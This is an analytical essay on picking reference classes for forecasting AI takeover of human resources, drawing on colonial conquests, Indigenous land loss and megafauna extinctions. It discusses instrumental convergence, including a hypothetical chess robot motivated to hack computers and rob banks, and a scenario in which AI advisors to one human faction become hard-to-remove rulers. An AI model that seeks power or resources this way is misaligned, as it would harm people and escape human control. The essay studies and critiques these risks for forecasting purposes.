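# Reference classes for a more capable agent taking humanity's resources

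## What a reference class is and what is being estimated

People own or govern almost all the farmland, power stations, savings and public institutions they depend on. AI systems may one day become more capable than people at most of the tasks that bring power or wealth, including planning, persuasion and research. Forecasters want to estimate how likely such systems (advanced AI, for short) are to take these resources. There are no earlier arrivals of advanced AI to count, so forecasters count other cases that seem similar: European powers landing among societies with weaker weapons, humans spreading into the ranges of other animals, foreign species getting loose on islands, and inventions that frightened the public and then did little harm. These cases give different probabilities, so a forecaster's estimate depends heavily on which ones she uses.

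### One driver, three frequencies

An insurer faces a smaller version of this problem when it gives a new driver a quote. Suppose the driver is 22, lives in a quiet town and drives a fast car. In this invented example, 12% of drivers her age had an accident last year, compared with 4% of drivers in her town and 8% of people who own her model of car. Each of these groups is a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one for their outcomes to inform a forecast of it. The percentage is the base rate, the frequency of the outcome within the class. To calculate it, the insurer has to count the drivers who had no accident as carefully as those who did. If the insurer chooses 12%, that becomes its prior, the probability it holds before looking at evidence specific to her. It would then lower the estimate if she had gone five years without a claim, or raise it if she had two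 speeding fines.

All three percentages are correct, and she belongs to all three groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) traces it to John Venn in the 1860s and Hans Reichenbach in the twentieth century. The paper gives an exact condition for the problem, which arises when one case belongs to two classes, neither class contains the other, and the outcome has a different frequency in each. When one class does contain the other, Reichenbach advised using the narrower one, as long as reliable statistics exist for it. But the class of people identical to our driver in every respect contains only her, so the insurer must ignore some of her features to get a usable sample, and the data alone do not determine which.

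Roth and Tolbert illustrate the trouble with a rodeo. A thousand people attend and only ten pay. Ten of those attending are former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Scout there. The chance that he slipped in without paying is 99% if we class him with the crowd, 10% with the Scouts and 33% with the Canadians. (As it happens, these particular numbers clear him: nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, only ten people paid, and nobody but Alfred could be the overlap. Slightly different numbers would leave the puzzle standing.)

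Some reference classes are better than others, even though no general rule picks the class. The historian John Hope Franklin, a black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington, was walking through the club when a white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were black and few of the members were, but every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin did not. She classified him by race when his clothes were in plain view and far more informative. Similarly, someone who rejects a comparison, such as the one between advanced AI and colonists, needs to name the feature that makes it a poor guide.

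Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the problem affect not only the frequency interpretation of probability but also its main rivals, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief. The problem is easier to handle when people make many predictions at once. If two models of hospital readmission both fit the records but disagree about a large number of patients, those patients form a class themselves, and what happens to them will show that at least one model is wrong. Roth and Tolbert prove that the problem shrinks at scale for this reason, but they also say that it remains for a single prediction. A forecast about advanced AI may be a single prediction, because advanced AI may arrive only once and people want the forecast beforehand.

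### The case for starting from past frequencies

The best-known argument for using base rates comes from a failed textbook project. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. His article *Beware the 'inside view'* recounts that, after about a year of work, he asked everyone to write down privately how long the draft would still take. Their estimates ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took another eight years to finish the book, which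 no school ever used.

Fox had known about the other teams all along, but his own estimate still fell within the optimistic range. He had forecast from the plan and the progress so far, which Kahneman calls the inside view. Such forecasts go wrong because a plan can fail for many reasons, such as a divorce, an illness or a quarrel with a ministry, each too improbable to foresee. The outside view starts from how similar cases turned out, so it accounts for such obstacles without anyone listing them.

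In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo argue that decision makers tend to treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They say that a forecaster who is equally good at both methods will usually come closer to the truth with the outside view. In *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner likewise observe that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and then adjust it.

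None of this justifies much confidence about AI. Kahneman says the accuracy of Fox's figures was surely a fluke and proves nothing, and he recommends the outside view only "if the reference class is properly chosen". Fox could name several teams that had done the same job, but nobody has such a list for advanced AI, and some critics think no past class fits it.

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) gathers frequencies for newly capable species, known extinction threats, governments and companies, past inventions, current AI systems, and defective products, and pools them into priors for advanced AI. It does not include colonial encounters.

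One worry about this exercise is what Freitas-Groff calls reference-class tennis, in which each side of a dispute picks the class that suits it and the argument makes no progress. His modest reply, which I think is about right for most such tables, is that some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing them at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number.

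 The more weight a forecaster gives to what humans did to other animals, for instance, the more worried about AI she should be.

### Why very different agents might want the same things

Past cases can also test a theory. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, listed acquiring resources among the drives he expected in almost any advanced AI system, whatever its purpose. He reasoned that most goals are easier to reach with more energy, material, computing power and money, so agents that choose their means well will want many of the same things even if their final goals are very different. A later text on Omohundro's site, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the example of a robot built only to play chess. The robot would benefit from faster computers and from money for chess tutors, so it has a motive to break into computers and rob banks. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent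 Will*, gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, add that a machine working on a mathematical problem would want the resources people depend on, and would recognise that people object and might get in its way.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claims that power is useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An argument that advanced AI would disempower humanity therefore has to show that it would lack such values or hold them too weakly. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*,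 is more sympathetic to the convergence claim. He models agents that maximise expected utility, with final goals drawn at random, and finds some truth in it. But an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants, so the claim is less predictive than it seems. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which is the situation that most worries people about advanced AI.

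So the argument gives a reason to expect the agent to want resources, but leaves open whether it would take them from someone else. History helps here because, as Freitas-Groff points out, if the theory holds for intelligent agents in general, it should hold for those that have already existed.

### Extinction, takeover and consent

Forecasts about advanced AI often combine outcomes that have different probabilities. Extinction means every human dies. Resource takeover means a more capable party gains lasting control of resources that another party held or lived on, without that other party's free consent. People could survive a takeover, much as gorillas survive in a world that humans run. A third possibility is that AI systems come to control a large share of the economy because people wanted them to. Savers who hand their pensions to a fund manager similarly give up daily control of the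 money, but they agreed to it and can take the money back.

Consent and takeover can be hard to tell apart. A government might let AI systems run its tax office because rival governments have done so, then find twenty years later that no official still knows how to run it. The government agreed at the start, but it is harder to say whether it agreed freely or still agrees. A forecaster who counts such cases as takeover will reach a higher estimate than one who does not.

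Freitas-Groff uses "takeover" more loosely, to mean the share of resources otherwise available to humans that advanced AI would control, whether or not humans consent. One input to this measure is a forecast of AI's share of the economy, much of which would presumably come from firms choosing to buy software. He notes that takeover in this sense could increase human potential, and that extinction is narrower than "existential risk", which also includes permanent disempowerment. His average of roughly 16–26% for AI control of human resources is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI takes them against our will.

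A further judgement is how bad each outcome would be. As Thorstad sets it out, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI goes from power-seeking to the full disempowerment of humanity in one step, and from disempowerment to existential catastrophe in another. One can accept the first step and dispute the second. The historical cases are relevant mainly to the first step.

### Shares, probabilities and rates

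A forecaster who expects advanced AI to control 20% of the world's resources may mean that it will certainly control a fifth. She may also mean that it has a one-in-five chance of taking everything, or a 40% chance of taking half, and will otherwise take nothing. People would prepare very differently for these three futures, but all of them have an expected share of 20%, which is the sum of each possible share multiplied by its probability.

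Two entries in Freitas-Groff's species data show how easily a probability can be confused with a share of resources. About 50% of large animal species died out shortly after humans arrived, and humans now use about 50% of the world's land. The first figure is a frequency across many species, so it can serve as the probability that a species picked at random from the group died out. The second is the share of land that one species took. Reading it as a 50% chance of takeover would be a mistake, because it doesn't measure how often newly capable species take land. Freitas-Groff acknowledges a similar mixture in his own totals, where, for past inventions, he uses the chance that an invention transforms society as a stand-in for the share of resources that AI would control.

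A similar confusion arises between the chance per attack and the chance per year. Starting from published estimates of deaths in biological attacks, Freitas-Groff puts the chance that a wartime attack kills eight billion people at 8.7 in 100,000. He counts six such attacks in 200 years, or 0.03 a year, which makes the annual chance about 2.6 in a million. For biological terrorism, the chance per attack is lower, about 1.1 in 100,000, but attacks come about once a year, so the annual chance is about the same. The wartime case is therefore nearly eight times as dangerous per attack, but terrorism is about four times as dangerous per year.

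For advanced AI, the rate per event seems more natural if most of the danger comes with its arrival, and the annual rate if the danger persists at a steady level for decades. Using an annual rate also requires an assumption about how fast AI acts. Humans spread across the continents over tens of thousands of years, and an AI system might do its equivalent much faster. For the first ten years after advanced AI arrives, Freitas-Groff multiplies the extinction rate for large animals by zero if AI moves at the pace of a biological species, and by about a quarter if computation sets the pace. Over fifty years, the multiplier stays at zero at the biological pace and rises to one at the computational pace.

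## Colonial encounters between unequal societies

Between 1519 and 1533, two Spanish expeditions that each began with a few hundred men brought down the two largest empires in the Americas. In a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Daniel Kokotajlo used these conquests and a Portuguese one to argue against the view that an AI system would need godlike technology to take over the world. He argues that a small force with somewhat better technology and cunning than its opponents can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even when it knows little about the place and when its own leaders are fighting one another. Kokotajlo is not a historian and took the stories from Wikipedia, so the troop numbers below are rough.

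### Three small expeditions

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, against his superiors' orders. On the way to Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital of more than 200,000 people, he fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor received him warily, and Cortés took him hostage in his palace and governed through him. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, Cortés left 200 men in the capital, beat the new force on the coast and enlisted the survivors. By the summer of 1520 the city was rising against the Spaniards, who fought their way out at night with heavy losses.

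Cortés took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs, and launched a general revolt with the Tlaxcalans while smallpox spread through the region. When the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, began in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Tenochtitlan fell that August, a little over two years after Cortés landed. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and ruled them too.

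Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a plague and a civil war. The emperor Atahualpa, who had just defeated his brother, let Pizarro approach because he promised peace and useful information. Pizarro's men fired on the emperor's retinue and seized him, and the rest of the Inca army backed away, perhaps fearing he would be killed. Pizarro gave orders through his prisoner for months, then killed Atahualpa, allied with some of the Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the city. The Spaniards also fought a civil war, and they did not control the whole region until 1572.

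In 1506 Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the ports that commanded trade across the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers and more support from home than either Spaniard, but he too depended on local allies. In several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did. He captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz within ten years of making the plan. But in 1513 he failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, and merchants went on carrying spices past it, so Kokotajlo is too generous in writing that he had completed the plan by that year.

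Kokotajlo asks what would have happened if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left. He doubts the warriors would have conquered Mexico, so he concludes that technology was only part of the advantage. He guesses that the rest was skill in strategy and diplomacy that came from practice. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent decades taking ports around Africa. The Aztecs and Incas had no such experience of Europeans, and they misjudged what the newcomers were willing to do.

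The alliances are the most useful part of the comparison. A Tlaxcalan in August 1521 could reasonably have described the fall of Tenochtitlán as a Tlaxcalan victory with Spanish help. Kokotajlo describes a similar scenario for AI, in which one group of people defeats another with advice from AI systems, and the AI systems end up as the real rulers. In this scenario, the AI systems need to be useful to one side of a human conflict and then hard to remove, but they never have to fight all of humanity.

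### Disease, ships and experience

Many readers of the essay objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, measles and other infections that had circulated in Eurasia for centuries, and epidemics eventually killed a very large share of them. If Mexico and Peru fell mainly because of epidemics that the Spanish had not planned, the conquests are weak evidence of what a more capable agent can do by planning and persuasion.

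Kokotajlo replies that plague played no part in Albuquerque's success. He adds that Cortés had already made much progress before smallpox arrived, that the epidemic struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that an enormous army still defended the capital at the end. He thinks disease helped the Spaniards mainly by causing disorder they could exploit. He accepts that epidemics later played a larger and more direct role by leaving too few people to compete with European settlers.

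His account of the timing seems right for Mexico and weaker for Peru. An epidemic had killed the previous Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and the civil war was a fight over the succession. Comparing the sizes of the two sides also understates what disease did. Defenders who outnumber an invader a thousand to one still outnumber him a hundred to one after nine in ten of them have died, but an army that has lost most of its officers usually has much less than a tenth of its former strength.

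The reply therefore depends heavily on Albuquerque. The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans had no general military superiority over Asian and African states before the late eighteenth century. They established themselves there by deferring to strong rulers on land, relying on local partners and operating at sea, which most of those rulers cared little about. Sharman attributes much of their success in the Americas to disease and native allies. If he is right, Albuquerque took ports from city-states and minor rulers at the edge of empires, and those empires could have resisted much harder if they had thought the ports worth fighting for.

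Sharman and Kokotajlo agree that Europeans did not win through overwhelming force. Kokotajlo concludes that a modest advantage can be enough, while Sharman holds that Europeans often had no advantage, which would make the early empires poor evidence that greater capability leads to takeover. They disagree partly about how to measure a capability gap, the difference in two parties' ability to achieve their aims when the other resists. Kokotajlo infers the conquistadors' cunning largely from the victories he uses it to explain. A forecaster needs a measure taken before the outcome is known, because she has to predict what a gap of a given size will lead to.

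### Conquests that failed

Kokotajlo considers whether he has simply picked lucky conquerors. He answers that three such men from one small region in one short period are unlikely to be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success. He also reports that he had never heard of Albuquerque before he guessed from the first two cases that there must be a third and searched for it.

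The early expeditions included more failures than he allows. Maya warriors drove Francisco Hernández de Córdoba off the coast of Yucatán in 1517, two years before Cortés landed, and he died of his wounds. Pizarro turned back from two voyages in the 1520s before his third succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Hernando de Soto, who had seen Pizarro capture the Inca emperor in Peru, landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men, spent years looking for a similar empire, and died without founding a colony. Narváez and de Soto had the same horses, steel and guns as Cortés and Pizarro, and de Soto had experience of a successful conquest, but these were evidently not enough where there was no central government to seize.

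The search that found Albuquerque was also a weak test, because someone looking for a successful conqueror in an age of conquest will probably find one, whatever the failure rate. A better test would list every Iberian expedition from, say, 1500 to 1550 before looking up how any of them ended.

This mistake, choosing cases because the outcome occurred in them, is called selection on the outcome. It makes any rate drawn from those cases too high. Suppose 200 small forces set out to conquer larger societies and 20 succeed. A writer collecting memorable conquests lists ten of the 20. The success rate on the list is 100%, but the true rate is 10%. The list could have been the same if 2,000 forces had set out and the true rate had been 1%. It leaves out the denominator, which is the total number of attempts.

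*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on thirteen ways in which AI far more capable than people could go wrong, openly selects its cases this way, pairing each danger with precedents in which a similar pattern has already caused serious harm. For takeover, it cites Cortés, Pizarro, the Portuguese, the British in Australia, the Normans in England, the Scramble for Africa, the Manchu conquest of China and the East India Company, all cases in which the newcomers won.

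Several of these conquerors also lost. The East India Company, which the essay presents as a trading firm that drifted into governing India, went to war with the Mughal empire in 1686, lost, and had to beg the emperor's pardon and pay a fine. In 1896, during the Scramble for Africa, an Ethiopian army destroyed an Italian one at Adwa. Neither defeat refutes the essay, which aims to show that fears about AI resemble things that have happened before. A list of harms can support that claim, but it can't show how likely a takeover is, even if reading a dozen such stories makes one feel nearly certain.

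Kokotajlo's main conclusion also holds, because he says only that such conquests are "occasionally possible", which one good case is enough to prove. It is harder to say how often they are possible. One reader of his essay asked why small, capable forces do not take over weak countries today, and suggested that foreign powers would punish them or that there is too little to gain. Anyone making a full count of attempts would also have to decide how to treat groups that had the means but never tried.

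### Which countries Europe colonised

Countries are easier to count than expeditions, because historians know what happened to nearly all of them. *Who was colonized and when?* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman, 2016) tries to explain statistically which non-European countries Western European powers colonised, and when. The working-paper version, *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization*, covers 111 present-day countries with about 95% of the population outside Europe. Western European powers colonised 92 of them between 1463 and 1937, a base rate of 83%.

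The 19 countries that Europeans did not colonise are all in Asia and Africa, where they colonised 62 of the 81 countries in the sample, or 77%. They colonised all 30 in the Americas and Oceania. This difference fits the view that disease was decisive, since people in the Americas and Oceania had little immunity to Eurasian infections. It fits the view that technology was decisive equally well, since the same peoples lacked steel weapons and firearms, so we cannot use these counts to decide between the two explanations.

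The study does, however, measure development before most of the conquests. It uses how long states had governed each territory by 1500, how many years had passed since its people took up farming, and an index of technology in 1500 that includes writing, ploughs, firearms and steel. Countries that scored higher were less likely to become colonies, and those that did became colonies later. Ertan and colleagues report in the published article that this pattern holds under several other measures and methods.

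The evidence is more convincing on when countries were colonised than on whether they were. In the working paper, statehood and technology each predict later colonisation at the 1% significance level, meaning that an association this strong would appear less than 1% of the time if there were no real one. They predict whether Europeans colonised a country at all only at the 10% level, and the history of farming is the stronger predictor. Together, the three measures account for about a quarter of the variation in which countries were colonised, while geography and malaria alone account for about half. Countries were less likely to be colonised if they were far from Europe by sea or if Europeans could reach them only by a long march overland. Malaria delayed colonisation but did not prevent it.

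The size of the gap mattered, as someone worried about advanced AI would expect, but so did distance. Distance would protect people much less against software that can run in any data centre and reach anyone with a telephone. The delays before colonisation are also worrying, because being able to resist early on gave little protection against an opponent that improved faster. The Mughal empire, which Babur founded in 1526, was at first too strong for Europeans to dominate, but India became a colony later, as the technological gap grew and the empire's organisation weakened.

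Some of the 19 countries count as escapes only because the study is limited to Western European colonisers. Seven are former Soviet republics in Central Asia and the Caucasus, which Russia conquered, and Japan colonised Korea and Taiwan. Including these, stronger outside powers took at least 101 of the 111 countries (91%). A popular count by Max Fisher of Vox, which The Society Pages relays, is stricter still and finds that only four countries escaped European colonialism completely.

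Japan is the clearest example of a society that escaped colonization. Its rulers expelled Portuguese traders in the 1630s and limited European contact to a small Dutch post at Nagasaki. They followed events abroad through that post, and the Dutch warned them before an American fleet arrived in 1853 to force the country open. Japan then acquired Western industry and weapons within a few decades. This supports Kokotajlo's idea that experience matters, because the Japanese knew far more about their visitors than Atahualpa knew about Pizarro.

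Siam, now Thailand, survived partly because Britain and France found it convenient to have a buffer between their colonies. It counts as an escape, although it gave up much of its land to both of them. The study counts Ethiopia as colonised, even though it beat Italy in 1896 and regained its independence five years after losing to Italy in 1936. Reclassifying Ethiopia as an escape changes the overall rate by less than one percentage point, but someone interested in permanent loss would surely do it.

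### The land that Indigenous nations lost

A table of countries counts the United States once, as a former colony that became independent, which leaves out what happened to the people who lived there before Europeans arrived. In *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, Farrell, Burow and colleagues compared the lands of Indigenous nations in the contiguous United States before and after dispossession. They used treaties, court records, government reports and the nations' own archives to record the counties where each nation had lived. For the present day, they used census maps of reservations and other recognised tribal areas.

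The best-known result from Farrell and colleagues is that Indigenous people lost 98.9% of their land, a figure that counts a piece of land once for every nation associated with it. If three nations lived in a county of 1,000 square kilometres and one of them now has a reservation of 50, counting the county three times gives a loss of 98.3%, from 3,000 to 50, while counting it once gives 95%. In the real data, the historical total is about 54.9 million square kilometres when overlapping lands are counted repeatedly, nearly eight times the area on the map. When Farrell and colleagues count each place once, the area falls from about 7.0 million square kilometres to 427,000, a loss of 93.9%. The 93.9% figure is the better measure of how much land Indigenous people lost as a whole, while the 98.9% figure gives more weight to places that several nations shared.

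Both figures are approximate. The data may count a whole county as the land of a nation that used one valley in it, which makes the loss look larger, while nations missing from the written record make the loss look smaller. The historical map also shows many nations where they lived just before their last forced move in the nineteenth century, by which time some had already lost land.

Of the individual nations in the historical data, 42.1% have no land today that the federal government or a state recognises as theirs. Every nation that still has land has less than before, and the typical one has 0.4% of its former area. Much of the land changed hands by treaty, so whether all of this loss counts as resource takeover depends on how freely the nations consented.

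The 94% figure describes a territory where settlers came in great numbers and won, so using it to represent colonial encounters is again selecting on the outcome. The same calculation for Japan would give a loss of roughly zero.

### Whether the control lasted

Resource takeover means lasting control, but the European colonial powers gave up or lost nearly all their large possessions, including India and most of Africa, in the decades after the Second World War. If takeover has to be permanent, the 83% figure is much too high.

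The size of the overestimate depends on who inherited the country. Ertan and colleagues point out that the people who gained independence were often the colonisers' own descendants, so colonisation was never really reversed. The United States, Canada and Australia are examples. Ertan and colleagues also report, using earlier work by Putterman and Weil, that in 11.5% of the world's countries, less than a tenth of the population's ancestry goes back to people who lived there in 1500. About 80% of the world's people live in countries where at least nine-tenths of the ancestry is local. Near-total replacement was therefore much rarer than colonial rule. Mexico and Peru lie between these extremes, with large Indigenous and mixed populations under states that Spaniards founded.

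Even where independence returned government to local people, it did not return the labour and minerals that colonial rulers had extracted over decades or centuries. The new states also inherited borders that often bore no relation to earlier ones. A forecaster could reasonably treat Nigeria either as a takeover that ended or as one whose gains the colonisers kept.

Decolonisation is the most hopeful part of this record for people facing advanced AI, but it may be the least applicable. Colonised people could learn the colonisers' languages, study their law, buy their rifles and appeal to voters in London or Paris. Both sides were the same species, and the gap between them in equipment and organisation could close within a generation or two. Humans might find it much harder to catch up with AI systems that kept improving.

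### One history, several rates

The table collects the rates. Each describes some part of the same history, and none comes from an invented example.

| What is counted | Outcome | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 111 non-European countries (Ertan and colleagues) | Western European power colonised it | 83% |
| The 30 of these in the Americas and Oceania | Same | 100% |
| The 81 of these in Asia and Africa | Same | 77% |
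| The world's land area (Ertan and colleagues) | Colony, dependency, dominion or former European colony by the Second World War | About 73% |
| Indigenous nations in the contiguous United States (Farrell and colleagues) | No recognised land today | 42% |
| The same nations | Less land than before | 100% |
| Mapped land of those nations | Lost | 94% |
| The world's countries (Ertan and colleagues) | Under a tenth of ancestry local since 1500 | 11.5% |
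| Pizarro's three expeditions towards Peru | Conquest | 33% |

The success rate per attempt can be low while the share of countries conquered is high, because a country may face many attempts and a single success is enough to conquer it. If each of eight successive attempts has a one-in-five chance of success, the chance that all eight fail is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the country falls about 83% of the time. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which real ones are not, since both invaders and defenders learn from earlier attempts. The rate per attempt is therefore the closer comparison for whether a particular AI system would succeed in seizing power, and the rate per country for whether people will still control their resources after decades of living with many such systems.

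Counting by country is flawed, though, because Europeans drew many of the borders, so colonisation partly determined what counts as a case. Before colonisation, the territory of Nigeria held several states and many smaller societies, each of which could have been counted separately. If colonial officials had split the territory into five countries, the table would list four more colonised countries, even though the same societies had been colonised.

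The 92 colonised countries are also not independent pieces of evidence. Eight Western European states did nearly all the colonising, they copied one another, and much of Africa fell within a few decades to powers using the same new rifles, steamships and medicines. A forecaster should therefore give the 83% much less weight than if 92 unrelated conquerors had taken the 92 countries. The cases still amount to more than one observation, because the differences between Japan, Ethiopia and Peru carry information about what protects a weaker society.

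## Humans and the species they displaced

Unlike colonised peoples, who could catch up with their rulers, gorillas cannot catch up with humans, and some writers on AI think people would be in something like the gorillas' position. Freitas-Groff quotes the best-known statement of this comparison, from a preview of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom says that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, so the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He adds that if machines came to surpass human brains in general intelligence, our fate would likewise depend on what the machines did.

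The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls his version the second species argument. Ngo argues that people will build machines much more intelligent than themselves, and that these machines will pursue large goals of their own that conflict with ours and end up controlling humanity's future. In ITPro's *Why risk analysts think AI now poses a serious threat*, Ryan Carey of Oxford University says he thinks a handful of modern humans with some modern technology could threaten the future of eight billion primates of another species. David Krueger of Cambridge adds that the stronger party need not want anyone dead. Humans drove many species extinct by changing the environment, and he says AI could change it until people found it hard to live in.

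The gorilla argument is about dependence. Gorillas depend on people whether people cut down their forest or guard it, so a forecaster who wants a probability from the comparison has to look at what humans did with their power. The number of species that died out and the share of the world that humans now use are both fairly easy to measure.

### The large animals that died out

Barnosky (2008), in *Megafauna biomass tradeoff as a driver of Quaternary and future extinctions*, calculates that half of the world's megafauna species (mammals weighing more than 44 kg) died out between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, including mammoths, ground sloths and sabre-toothed cats. Two-thirds of the genera (groups of closely related species) also disappeared. This share is higher because the genera that died out contained fewer species, on average, than those that survived.

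Australia lost 88% of its genera of large mammals, South America 83%, North America 72%, Eurasia 35% and Africa 21%. Barnosky points out that humans evolved in Africa, so animals there had lived with them and their ancestors for longer than animals anywhere else. Similarly, in the colonial record, societies that knew little about the newcomers often did worst. But the African figure may overstate how much long contact protected animals. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) describes how Africa had already lost many large predators and plant-eaters before our species appeared, and cites emerging evidence that earlier human relatives were partly responsible. If so, the African species most vulnerable to humans had died out before Barnosky's count began.

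The 50% rate also depends on counting only large animals. Svenning and colleagues report that 11 of 57 plant-eating species weighing a tonne or more survived, while very few mammals of 1–9 kg died out. People weigh enough to count as megafauna, but weight probably mattered because large animals breed slowly and live at low densities, so even light hunting could kill them faster than they reproduced. People also breed slowly, but there are eight billion of us, spread across every continent. However, many of the species that died out could also live in a wide range of climates and habitats. For mammals of all sizes, Freitas-Groff uses a projection that 15.9% of species will be extinct within 100 years.

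### Hunters or climate

If the climate killed the mammoths, we can learn little from their extinction about what more capable agents do. Researchers have argued about the cause for over 200 years, partly because the ice age was ending as humans spread.

Svenning and colleagues conclude that humans were the main cause. Large mammals had survived many earlier glacial cycles, some more severe than the last. The extinctions also came at different times: mainly 60,000 to 40,000 years ago in Australia, from about 20,000 to 15,000 years ago in the Americas, and only about 600 years ago in New Zealand. The spread of humans would produce this sequence, while a change in the world's climate would not obviously do so. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) reached a similar conclusion by comparing losses country by country.

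Animals that survived also provide evidence. In *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, Bergman and colleagues used the genomes of 139 living species to estimate their past population sizes, and found declines in 91% of them. The declines became widespread between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, and the expansion of *Homo sapiens* explained them better than changes in climate did.

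North America is harder to explain. *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes* (Broughton and Weitzel, 2018) used the number of radiocarbon dates from each period to roughly estimate human and animal numbers. Hunting seemed to explain three of the extinctions studied, and climate change fitted five others. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (Stewart and colleagues) then analysed the same data with a different statistical method and found that animal numbers followed the climate and had no relationship with human numbers. Critics objected that no accurate guide to population exists for this period, but Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) stood by the result in their reply. Even if they are right about the numbers, a few hunters might have done great damage to slow-breeding animals while leaving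 little for archaeologists to date.

Direct evidence of hunting is scarce, as the essay *Destructive by nature?* acknowledges, and some of it is weaker than it first seemed. Múlt-kor's *Mégsem a túlvadászat okozhatta a mamutok kipusztulását* (2026) reports on an American study which argues that stone tools found beside the bones of large mammals could be a sign of scavenging as well as hunting. *Australia's First Peoples* re-examines a cut bone from Australia that others had taken as evidence of butchery, and concludes that someone probably cut it after it had fossilised.

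Many researchers think both climate and humans mattered. *Coupled climate-human drivers of Late Quaternary megafaunal decline* (Venugopal, Timmermann and colleagues, 2026) found in a computer model that a harsh climate weakened the animals and that the spread of modern humans was crucial in driving them extinct. The global evidence for a large human role seems strong, especially since the last islands to lose their big animals did so when the climate was fairly stable. But the rate attributed to humans should be somewhat below 50%. If climate alone caused a third of the extinctions, for example, the rate would fall to about 33%. That change is modest compared with the effect of choosing a different measure or denominator.

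### How much of the world humans use

Most species that humans displaced did not go extinct, so extinction rates leave out much of what humans took. Freitas-Groff collects several measures of what humans now control. The table adds an estimate by Helmut Haberl and colleagues (2007) of the share of land plant growth that people take by harvesting or burning plants or by converting land to less productive uses. It also includes Bergman and colleagues' estimate of what large animals have lost.

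| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Weight of all living things, in humans and their livestock (Freitas-Groff) | 0.016% |
| Weight of all animals, in humans and their livestock (Freitas-Groff) | 4% |
| Land that humans have modified (Freitas-Groff) | 14.6% |
| Earth's surface that humans use, including the oceans (Freitas-Groff) | 15% |
| Yearly plant growth on land that humans take (Haberl and colleagues) | About 24% |
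| Land that humans use (Freitas-Groff) | 50% |
| Total weight of large animals lost over 50,000 years (Bergman and colleagues) | 92–95% |

Freitas-Groff's own figures differ by a factor of more than 3,000, although they all describe the same species, and some need correcting. The 50% appears to be an estimate of farming's share of habitable land, which excludes ice and barren ground. Farming covers a little over a third of all land. The two figures for weight seem to include livestock but not people. Adding people would raise them to about 7% of the weight of all animals and 0.03% of the weight of all living things.

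Even when corrected, weight is a poor measure of control. Most living matter is plants, and much of that is wood, so a company could own every forest in Finland and decide when to fell each tree without adding to the human total. Land use comes closer to what people fear losing to AI. But a sheep pasture where foxes and hares still live counts the same as a car park, which is partly why measures that adjust for how heavily people have altered the land are lower. Of the seven measures, the share of plant growth is perhaps the best for showing what humans take, because nearly all land animals ultimately live on plants and cannot eat what people have already harvested.

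The last row of the table measures how much the earlier occupants lost, while the other rows measure how much of the world the newcomers gained. A person wondering whether AI will take her savings and farmland cares much more about her own loss than about whether AI controls only a tiny share of the matter on Earth. The large animals' loss was almost complete, although climate may have caused some of it.

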